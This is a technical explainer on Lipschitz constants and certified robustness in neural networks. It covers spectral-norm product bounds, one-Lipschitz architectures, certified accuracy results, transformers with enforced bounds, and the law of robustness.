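| Measure | Original network | First layer × 10, output layer ÷ 10 | Second neuron only: input weight × 10, output weight ÷ 10 | Output weights and threshold × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Linear pieces | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
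| Sum of squared weights | 37 | 3,400 | 1,620 | 334 |
| Product of spectral norms | 7.35 | 7.35 | 56.7 | 73.5 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Margin at (2, 2) divided by product | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Robust radius at (2, 2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two changes do not change the function, and the third changes the scores but not the decisions. Dividing the margin by the product removes the effect of the third change, but not the effect of rescaling a single neuron.

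Luo and colleagues mention path-based measures that avoid this problem. One is the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. In the example, the path norm is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and rescaling neurons cannot change it.

### From weight norms to a robust radius

Four premises lead from the weights to a guaranteed distance:

1. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm. The layer turns an input x into Wx + b. For two inputs x and y, the bias cancels, so the outputs differ by W(x − y).
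2. ReLU never stretches distances. Two positive numbers stay the same distance apart, two negative numbers both become 0, and a positive and a negative number move closer together. Since no neuron's output changes by more than its total does, the length of the whole list of changes cannot grow either.
3. When one layer follows another, their largest stretching factors multiply. If the first layer at most triples a distance and the second at most doubles it, together they multiply it by at most six.
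4. With a single score, the answer cannot change until the score has moved by the output margin.

For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, it follows that

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

and

robust radius ≥ margin / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖)

where the norms are spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first bound of this kind. In the example, the product is √18 × √3 = 7.35, compared with a true constant of 5. At (2, 2), the margin of 4 therefore guarantees a distance of 0.54, while the true robust radius is 0.8. At (0, −1), the guarantee is 1.36 and the true radius 2.8.

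The guarantee shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an input, the same calculation proves that it also misclassifies all nearby inputs, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms of AlexNet's eight layers, which ranged from 2.75 to 11, with a product of about 790,000. The product of 36 million in the previous section came from another copy of AlexNet. They noted that instability can begin in the first layer, since even that layer can nearly triple the distance between two inputs.

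### Several classes

With several classes, L limits how far the whole list of scores can move, which is where the factor √2 mentioned earlier comes from. Suppose the predicted class leads by a margin M. The shortest move that closes the gap lowers the leading score by M/2 and raises the runner-up's by M/2. The length of this move is √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2, so

robust radius ≥ M / (√2 · L)

If we measure both inputs and scores with the maximum norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2, because both scores can change by the full amount at once. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that these factors are the best possible if L and the margin are all we know about the network.

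Knowing more about the scores can improve the bound. We can write the three-neuron network with two scores, f(x) for "yes" and a fixed 10 for "no". Only f(x) changes with the input, so the factor √2 is unnecessary. Including it reduces the guarantee at (2, 2) from 4/5 = 0.8 to 0.57. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) therefore bounds the difference between each pair of scores directly, which gives larger certified radii.

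### Other layers and norms

Max-pooling, which replaces each window of values by the largest one, can stretch distances when its windows overlap. Szegedy and colleagues assumed it never does, but Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove this only for windows that do not overlap. If a value can appear in up to m windows, Euclidean distances can grow by a factor of up to √m. For example, suppose three values are all 0 and the windows are the first two and the last two. Raising the middle value by 1 raises both outputs by 1, so the output moves by √2. AlexNet's pooling windows overlap, so its product bound needs an extra factor for each pooling layer.

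GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use, can stretch a distance by a factor of about 1.13, which compounds to 4.3 over twelve layers. Luo and colleagues also correct Scaman and Virmaux's factor for the sigmoid from 1 to 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but for ten sigmoid layers that bound is about a million times larger than necessary.

A residual layer outputs x + φ(x), where x is its input and φ is some function. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ, because a change in x and the resulting change in φ(x) might point the same way. They don't always do so. For example, x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), which has a constant of 1, while the bound is 2. With fifty such layers, the bound would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

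The argument also works for the maximum norm. The factor for a linear layer is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). In the three-neuron network, this factor is 4 for the hidden layer and 3 for the output layer, so the bound is 12. The true constant under that norm is 7.

### Where the bound is loose

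The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant when the layers' strongest directions do not line up. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 100 and 0.01, and the second multiplies the results by 0.01 and 100. Each layer has a spectral norm of 100, so the product bound is 10,000. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most. With a ReLU between the layers, the network leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to 0, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

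Rescaling the neurons makes the product bound tight in this case. If we divide the first neuron's input weight by 100, multiply the second's by 100, and adjust their output weights to keep the function unchanged, every nonzero weight becomes 1 and so does the bound. A product bound can therefore be loose partly because of how the weights are scaled, not because of the function.

In the three-neuron network, rescaling lowers the product bound very little, to √52 (about 7.21) at best. The bound stays above the Lipschitz constant of 5 because the spectral norm of the hidden layer includes both the first and third neurons, which are never on together. If we removed the third neuron, the Lipschitz constant would still be 5, and rescaling would lower the product bound to exactly 5.

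Multiplying the weight matrices together and taking the norm of the result would give a smaller number but not a valid bound. In the example, the combined matrix is (0, 4), whose norm of 4 is below the true constant of 5. This happens because the first and third neurons cancel in the matrix product, while in the network one of them is always off. Bartlett and colleagues observe that the combined matrix can even be zero when the network's function is not. For example, the matrices of the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) multiply to zero, but the network computes |x|.

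Khromov and Singh measured how loose the product bound is on a small trained network that sorts points in a square into three classes. The largest Jacobian norm was 136 at the training points and 144 among a million points spread over the square, while the product bound was 389. A bound 2.7 times too large may still be useful, but the looseness tends to multiply with depth. On the image classifier ResNet50, they found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the upper and lower bounds.

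### Large norms do not prove sensitivity

Weight norms give only an upper bound on a network's sensitivity, so a network with large norms can still be insensitive. For example, the network 1000·ReLU(x) − 1000·ReLU(x) outputs zero everywhere, but multiplying its layers' norms gives a bound of 2,000, and rescaling the neurons cannot lower it.

When Szegedy and colleagues introduced the product bound, they also warned that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist. They wrote that a small bound guarantees there are none, but this holds only if the bound is small compared with the margin, since scaling down the output weights and threshold shrinks the bound without moving the decision boundary.

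A classifier can be robust even if its exact Lipschitz constant is large, as the earlier one-input network with a slope of 1,000 showed. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) argues that the same is true of trained classifiers that separate the data well. Its training method adjusts the function's smoothness to the width of the margin and improved certified robustness on several photo datasets.

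### Whether the margin is a distance

Bartlett and colleagues connect margins to adversarial examples by describing the margin as the distance an input must travel before its label changes. This is not literally true, because rescaling the scores changes the margin without moving the decision boundary.

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. A ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with residual layers, had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The margin therefore fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. A classifier built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, more than three times the length of that perturbation. This radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the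 ResNet's.

Comparing raw margins across networks can therefore mislead. Bartlett and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but the margins for random labels were smaller once both sets were divided by the networks' spectral complexity. This measure is the product of the spectral norms multiplied by a correction for how the weights are spread over the neurons. The researchers developed it to bound the error on new data, and the correction is not needed to bound sensitivity. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins.

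Within a single network, L is the same for every input, so an input with a larger margin also has a larger guaranteed distance. Its true distance can still be smaller than that of an input with a smaller margin. In the three-neuron network, (4, −1) has a margin of 2 and a robust radius of 0.67, while (1, 1) has a margin of 3 and a robust radius of only 0.6. The radius is larger at (4, −1) because the score changes more slowly around that point.

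Bartlett and colleagues tested this connection by adding uniform random noise at a scale of 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins. The network's label changed in 5.86 per cent of cases, compared with 0.04 per cent for high-margin images given the same noise. This is good evidence that, in this network, margins help predict which inputs are vulnerable to noise.

It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations. If the noise on each of an image's 3,072 values was uniform between −0.15 and 0.15, its standard deviation was about 0.087. Near a flat decision boundary, such noise would change the label of an image with a robust radius of 0.26, three times that standard deviation, only about once in 740 tries. But an attacker could change the label by altering each value by only about 0.005 on average,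 roughly one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the connection with attacks instead of noise. They studied classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked inputs. For each of 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary using an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation in the maximum norm. They then compared the images' ranking by distance with their ranking by margin.

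The two orders were similar for most of the classifiers, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At that value, about 93 per cent of pairs of images are in the same order by both measures. The correlation was much weaker for two classifiers, both trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. The distances are upper estimates because they come from an attack. As a check, the researchers used them to calculate robust accuracy, and the results for CIFAR-10 differed from those of a standard set of attacks by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

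Ngnawé and colleagues also point out that a finite Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee that margin and distance agree. It only limits each margin to at most L times the input's distance from the decision boundary, so an input far from the boundary may still have a tiny margin. The agreement they found comes from how these classifiers were trained, and it needs to be checked for each new classifier.

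### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, break the first premise. They represent text as a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens (after some fixed linear maps). In dot-product attention, the usual kind, softmax computes the weights from the dot products between tokens. The layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so there is no fixed matrix whose spectral norm could limit the stretching.

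Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The simplest case has N tokens, each a single number. The new value of token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ·xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ)

and a is a fixed number other than zero. If xᵢ is 0, every exponent is 0, so all N weights equal 1/N and fᵢ is the mean of the tokens. A small increase in xᵢ shifts weight towards the larger tokens if a is positive, and towards the smaller ones if a is negative. The farther apart the tokens are, the faster the average moves. At xᵢ = 0, its rate of change is

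∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens, including the one at zero. The variance has no upper limit, so the rate of change has none either.

For example, let a = 1 and let the tokens be 0, t and −t. Their variance is 2t²/3, so the rate of change for the first token is 1 when t = 1, 67 when t = 10 and 6,667 when t = 100. Adding biases to the linear maps inside the layer does not solve the problem.

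The constant is finite if the tokens stay within a bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a finite bound can still be too large to be useful. Luo and colleagues report a bound by Castin and colleagues for n tokens with vectors of length at most R:

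L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n)

Here V is the matrix the layer applies to the tokens before averaging them, and A is the matrix it uses to compare them. With 1,000 tokens, R = 10 and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 11,000 for a single layer. If twelve consecutive layers each had this bound, the product of their bounds would be about 3 × 10⁴⁸.

Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It has no finite Lipschitz constant either. For example, layer normalisation turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which multiplies the distance between them by 1,000, and this factor grows without limit as the entries approach zero. Implementations usually add a small number before dividing, which makes the constant finite but possibly very large.

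For these reasons, Khromov and Singh could report only lower bounds for a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention. Without a finite global constant to divide the margin by, a useful guarantee for a transformer has to rely on a local bound around each input. The model may still be insensitive to small changes around a particular input. In the example with three tokens, the rate of change is only 1 when the tokens are 0, 1 and −1.

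## Networks constrained to have low sensitivity

The product bound is loose on ordinary networks because ordinary training doesn't keep it tight. Researchers can instead design the layers so that the bound is small from the start. In a one-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does. Researchers usually build one by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. The output margin divided by √2 is then a guaranteed radius, which takes a single run of the network to compute.

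The hardness results for Lipschitz constants concern algorithms that must work on every network, so they don't rule out building networks constrained to have low sensitivity. Kuang and Lin (2026) remark in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* that, counterintuitively, training and certifying a network together is easier than certifying an arbitrary one.

### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the three-neuron network, it divides the hidden weights by √18 and the output weights by √3. Because all the biases are zero, the output shrinks by a factor of 7.35, and the threshold has to fall from 10 to 1.36 to keep the answers the same.

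The product bound is now 1, but the steepest slope is only 5/7.35 = 0.68, so nearly a third of the permitted slope is unused. At (2, 2), the margin is 4/7.35 = 0.54, so the guaranteed radius is unchanged. The true radius is still 0.8.

The gradient at (2, 2) shrinks in two steps on its way back from the output. The output weights form a vector of length 1. The third neuron is off, which removes its share and reduces the length to 0.82. The hidden layer then reduces it to 0.68, because that layer's maximum stretching factor of 1 applies only in a different direction. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, argue that a one-Lipschitz network can reach its maximum sensitivity of 1 only if every layer preserves the gradient's length.

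### Orthogonal layers

A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. The singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or reflection does.

Ordinary training steps don't preserve orthogonality. To maintain it, Anil and colleagues use Björck's iteration, which in its simplest form replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. Repeating this takes a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They run two or three iterations at a time during training, and 15 or more at the end. Adding a penalty for departures from orthogonality to the loss takes less computation, but leaves the weights only nearly orthogonal.

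Other methods compute the matrix from unrestricted numbers, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. With two inputs, for example, the exponential of the matrix with rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) is a rotation by the angle a, in radians. Training can change a to any value, and the layer remains a rotation.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each training step. The rotation is computed as a matrix exponential, and because it is small, a few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. After each pass through the training data, the method replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error.

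Image classifiers usually contain convolutions, which compute each output pixel from a small window of input pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image, so their network, LipNeXt, uses shifts to move information between pixels and orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

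### Why ReLU is a poor fit

Even with orthogonal weights, the product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant if the activation function shrinks the gradient. For example, |x| can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs and also has spectral norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, but the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

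Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove that, under the maximum norm, no plain feed-forward ReLU network can compute |x| with a product bound below 2. They add the sizes of all changes in a function's slope to the absolute slopes at its two ends. This total is 2 for a straight line of slope 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. Applying ReLU never raises the total, and a weighted sum of functions raises it at most in proportion to the absolute weights. A network with product bound k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2 for |x|.

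The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant grows with the number of corners. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten corners has a total of 22, so its product bound is at least 11, while its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. Training a network to keep the bound low therefore discourages such functions, even when they would fit the data.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to Euclidean length by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its stretching factor under the maximum norm. This is false, because the first layer of the network that computes |x| has a spectral norm of √2 and a maximum-norm factor of 1. Anil and colleagues do prove a related result for Euclidean length. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation is a non-decreasing function of one number with slope at most 1. If the network's gradient has length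 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. For ReLU, this is because a neuron that is off blocks part of the gradient, so every neuron that affects the output has to stay on.

Their solution is an activation function that sorts its inputs. MaxMin takes inputs in pairs and outputs the larger of each pair, then the smaller. GroupSort does the same with larger groups. Sorting changes only the order of the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the output layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have spectral norm 1, so the bound is exact.

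The absolute value can also be used as an activation, and LipNeXt applies it to some neurons while leaving the others unchanged. Using it in the three-neuron network makes the guaranteed radius at (2, 2) equal to the true radius. Divided by 5, the network's function is 0.6·|x1| + 0.8·ReLU(x2), with a threshold of 2. If one neuron computes |x1| and another computes ReLU(x2), the hidden weights have spectral norm 1, and so do the output weights (0.6, 0.8). The function's value at (2, 2) is 2.8, so the guaranteed radius is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8.

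Huster and colleagues called for networks that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant while keeping the bound tight. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate every one-Lipschitz function, though Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses the maximum norm and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean length. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that one-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any one-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. A residual layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), for example, which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. Whether such networks can approximate any one-Lipschitz function with several outputs, the kind most classifiers need, is an open question.

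### Certified accuracy

A one-Lipschitz network may still have margins so small that its guarantees are useless. Training therefore has to encourage large margins, for instance by adding a penalty whenever the correct class leads by less than √2·ε, where ε is the intended radius.

The most common test limits perturbations to a Euclidean length of 36/255, or about 0.14. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one brightness step. The table gives results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and two earlier networks, LiResNet and BRONet (2025). Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

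| Test set | Perturbation limit | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
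| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet, 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LiResNet, 51 million | No | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The bound has become useful, but only for small perturbations. The certified accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network falls from 81.7 per cent to 68.6 per cent when the perturbation limit doubles, and to 55.8 per cent when it triples.

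Adversarially trained networks have no guarantee but withstand larger perturbations. Brau and colleagues report a best robust accuracy of 74 per cent on CIFAR-10, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images. The attacker in this test may change every value in the image by up to 8/255, which allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, twelve times the limit in the table. The table's test also allows some changes that this one forbids, such as a change of 36/255 to a single value. Still, a Euclidean guarantee would have to reach 1.74 to cover every change this attacker can make, and current certified radii are far smaller.

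A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

### Capacity, data or the constraint itself

Certified accuracy remains far below what people achieve, but the Lipschitz constraint itself rules out very little. Dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it one-Lipschitz without changing any of its answers. For two classes, *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that the score of the most accurate possible classifier can be replaced with the signed distance to its decision boundary. The resulting function is one-Lipschitz and just as accurate, and its certificates equal the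 true robust radii.

The distances between images also allow such a function. Huster and colleagues found that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. A one-Lipschitz function could therefore certify those images up to a radius of 2.29, about 16 times 36/255. The function they construct memorises the images, so it would probably do badly on new ones.

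Their own networks did not come close to this limit even on the training data, and adding layers or neurons hardly helped. They concluded that the networks were too inflexible to fit the data. Five years later, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) still described fitting the training data as the harder part for one-Lipschitz networks.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that one-Lipschitz networks can fit the training images robustly, and can learn to classify new images accurately when robustness isn't required. The networks struggle to classify new images robustly, which suggests a lack of data.

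Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, each input has many entries of +1 or −1 and one tiny extra entry. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large entries, and the sign of the tiny entry always matches that label. A classifier can be perfectly accurate by using only the tiny entry, but an attacker can erase that entry with a very small change. A robust classifier must therefore predict the label from the large entries. Because the rule is arbitrary, training examples determine the labels only for the combinations they contain.

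Sixteen large entries give 65,536 combinations. A thousand examples cover at most 1.5 per cent of them, and the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy therefore averages less than 51 per cent, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Real photographs follow far more regular rules, so the theorem shows only that this problem can occur.

Their experiments give some reason to think that a milder version of it occurs in practice. Ordinary classifiers still did well when CIFAR-10 images were projected onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images. A robust classifier can't rely on such faint differences. More data also helped reliably. Brau and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of about 5 per cent in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set. At that rate, each further gain requires twice as many new images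 as the last.

Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that what most limits accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. With generated images, doubling the size again improved both. This suggests that the main limit on CIFAR-10 was a lack of data.

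By contrast, on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, larger networks did better without extra images. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a limit of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Capacity therefore still matters on this dataset, as expected from the law of robustness, which the next section covers. Depth helped less, with certified accuracy staying at about 27 per cent when the number of layers increased from 64 to 128.

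### Transformers with enforced bounds

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a one-Lipschitz transformer needs changes to its architecture as well as smaller weights. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation, divided GELU by its maximum slope, and scaled down the dot products inside attention. They also limited the size of the token vectors at the input and the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

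The researchers first tried their weight limits on small image classifiers. Two networks with about 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. They trained the two networks with different optimisation algorithms, so the lower bound may not be the only reason for the difference.

Their language models show how much the constraint costs. All the models in the table have the same basic design, with 145 million parameters in the constrained versions, and accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicts correctly:

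| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The constrained model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as much text, and its bound provides no useful guarantee. A much smaller model, with three layers and about 2 million parameters, did better under a tight limit, reaching 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. But its task was easier, so we can't tell from this comparison whether its smaller size helped.

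Depth explains much of the growth in the bound. In a model with N residual layers, each layer outputs (N − 1)/N of its input plus 1/N of the output of a block of operations. If the block's Lipschitz constant is 1, the layer's is also 1 for any N. But a block with two weight matrices of norm 16 can have a constant of 16 × 16 = 256. With 12 layers, each layer's bound is (11 + 256)/12, or about 22, and the product for all 12 is about 10¹⁶. Attention increases the bound much further, because its own bound grows with the size of the token vectors, and the limit on that size also rises from layer to layer.

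The true Lipschitz constant of the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ may be far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their bound is loose, but the evidence is indirect, since a function whose values stay small can still change steeply. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

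## Whether small networks must be sensitive

The bounds in the last two sections imply that a network with small weights has low sensitivity. Other theory implies that a small or inflexible network has high sensitivity if it fits its training data.

### Classifiers too inflexible for their task

Fawzi and colleagues argued in 2015 that classifiers are unstable because they aren't flexible enough for their task. They measured robustness by the average robust radius over the data and proved upper limits on this average that hold for whole families of classifiers, whatever the training method.

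If a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, its average robust radius is at most half the distance between the class means. An input's robust radius is its distance from the decision boundary, which equals the absolute value of its score when the weights are scaled to length 1 and the threshold is set to 0. Under these assumptions, the average radius is half the gap between the two classes' average scores. Because the score is linear, this gap equals the difference in score between the two class means, which can't exceed the distance between them.

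In the images of vertical and horizontal lines from the first section, the class means are very close. The lines occur equally often in every position, so both average images are uniform grey and differ only in brightness. If every pixel is brighter by a in one class and darker by a in the other, the limit for d pixels is a·√d. With four pixels and a = 0.05, the limit is 0.1, although the pixels in each line have values near 1.

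For quadratic classifiers, the limit depends instead on the average product of each pair of pixels. These averages differ much more between the classes, because two pixels in the same column are bright together only when the line is vertical. A quadratic classifier can therefore have a much larger average radius. The argument supports the inflexibility hypothesis for these two families, but it doesn't show how large a neural network must be to be robust.

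### One neuron for each data point

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, related robustness to the number of neurons. They considered networks with one hidden layer of k neurons (which they call two-layer networks because they count the output layer). The training set has n inputs drawn at random from the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of

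L ≥ c·√(n/k)

where c is a fixed positive number.

A function can fit the data without being steep. In a space of many dimensions, random points on the sphere are nearly at right angles, so with high probability every two of them are at least 1 apart. A function that rises from −1 to +1 over a distance of 1 has a slope of 2, so some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 fits all the labels. According to the conjecture, a network needs about one neuron per data point to fit them with a similarly small Lipschitz constant.

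One neuron per input is enough to fit the labels with a small Lipschitz constant. For each input xᵢ, the network has a neuron ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) with an output weight of 10 or −10, depending on the label. The network's output is then +1 or −1 at each xᵢ and zero except near these inputs. No two neurons are active at the same time, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 10 for any number of inputs.

A network needs only about n/d neurons to fit the labels if its sensitivity doesn't matter. For 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 10 neurons, and the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then c·√1000, or about 32c. Reducing the Lipschitz constant to a small fixed number would take about 10,000 neurons. For sizes in between, the best networks that Bubeck and colleagues could construct with k neurons have Lipschitz constants of order n/k, up to a logarithmic factor. This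 falls as the network grows but is larger than √(n/k).

They proved parts of the conjecture, and one of their arguments gives a bound of √(d/k) instead of √(n/k) when n is at least d. The output depends on the input only through k weighted sums, so a change in the input affects the output only through its component in the subspace spanned by the k weight vectors. Two inputs with opposite labels are about √2 apart, but the component of their difference in that subspace is typically only about √(2k/d) long, and the output has to change by 2 over this shorter distance. With 10 neurons and 1,000 dimensions, the component is about 0.14 long, so the slope has to reach about 14.

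Another result replaces the Lipschitz constant with the product bound. It uses a sum over neurons, in which each neuron contributes the length of its input weight vector times the absolute value of its output weight. For a network without biases to fit random labels, this sum must be at least √n. The sum is also at most √k times the product bound, so the product bound is at least √(n/k). In the three-neuron network, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and √3 times the product bound of 7.35 is 12.7. But a network with a large product bound is not necessarily sensitive.

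### The universal law

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of robustness for networks of any depth. Suppose that a network has p parameters and that random noise in the labels has variance σ². If the network's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε, then with high probability

L ≥ C·ε·√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a fixed positive number. The theorem assumes that the weights are not too large and that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. It measures distances on a scale where a typical input has length about 1. A network with one hidden layer of k neurons has about kd parameters, which turns the bound into √(n/k), as in the conjecture. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, while fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

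The proof has four steps:

1. Write each label as g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label for input x and z is the noise. The mean squared error of a network f is the mean of z², minus twice the mean of z·(f − g), plus the mean of (f − g)². The mean of z² is close to σ². An error of σ² − ε or less therefore requires the mean of z·(f − g) to be at least about ε/2. Since g doesn't depend on the noise, the mean of z·g is close to zero. The network's outputs must therefore correlate with the noise.
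2. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function is nearly constant on most of the data distribution. The probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)), where c is now a constant of the distribution. A function with Lipschitz constant L thus typically stays within about L/√d of its average. For L = 1 and d = 3,072, this is 0.018, while the labels −1 and +1 are 2 apart.
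3. A constant output can't correlate with the noise, because positive and negative noise cancel. Only the small variations around the average can, and they give the mean of z·f a typical size of L/√(nd). For a single function chosen in advance, the probability of reaching ε/2 by luck is about exp(−ε²nd/L²), leaving out constant factors in the exponent.
4. There are only so many functions to try. Round each parameter to one of N values. If the weights are bounded and small changes to them have small effects, every network is close to one of these Nᵖ rounded networks. The probability that at least one of them matches the noise is at most Nᵖ·exp(−ε²nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about ε·√(nd/(p·ln N)).

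### Noise, and fitting it

No such bound holds without label noise. Suppose the labels are the scores of the three-neuron network itself. Its 13 parameters then fit a million inputs exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 5. Adding thousands of input coordinates that don't affect the network's output makes d large without changing this constant. A small network can therefore be accurate and insensitive if the rule behind the labels is simple.

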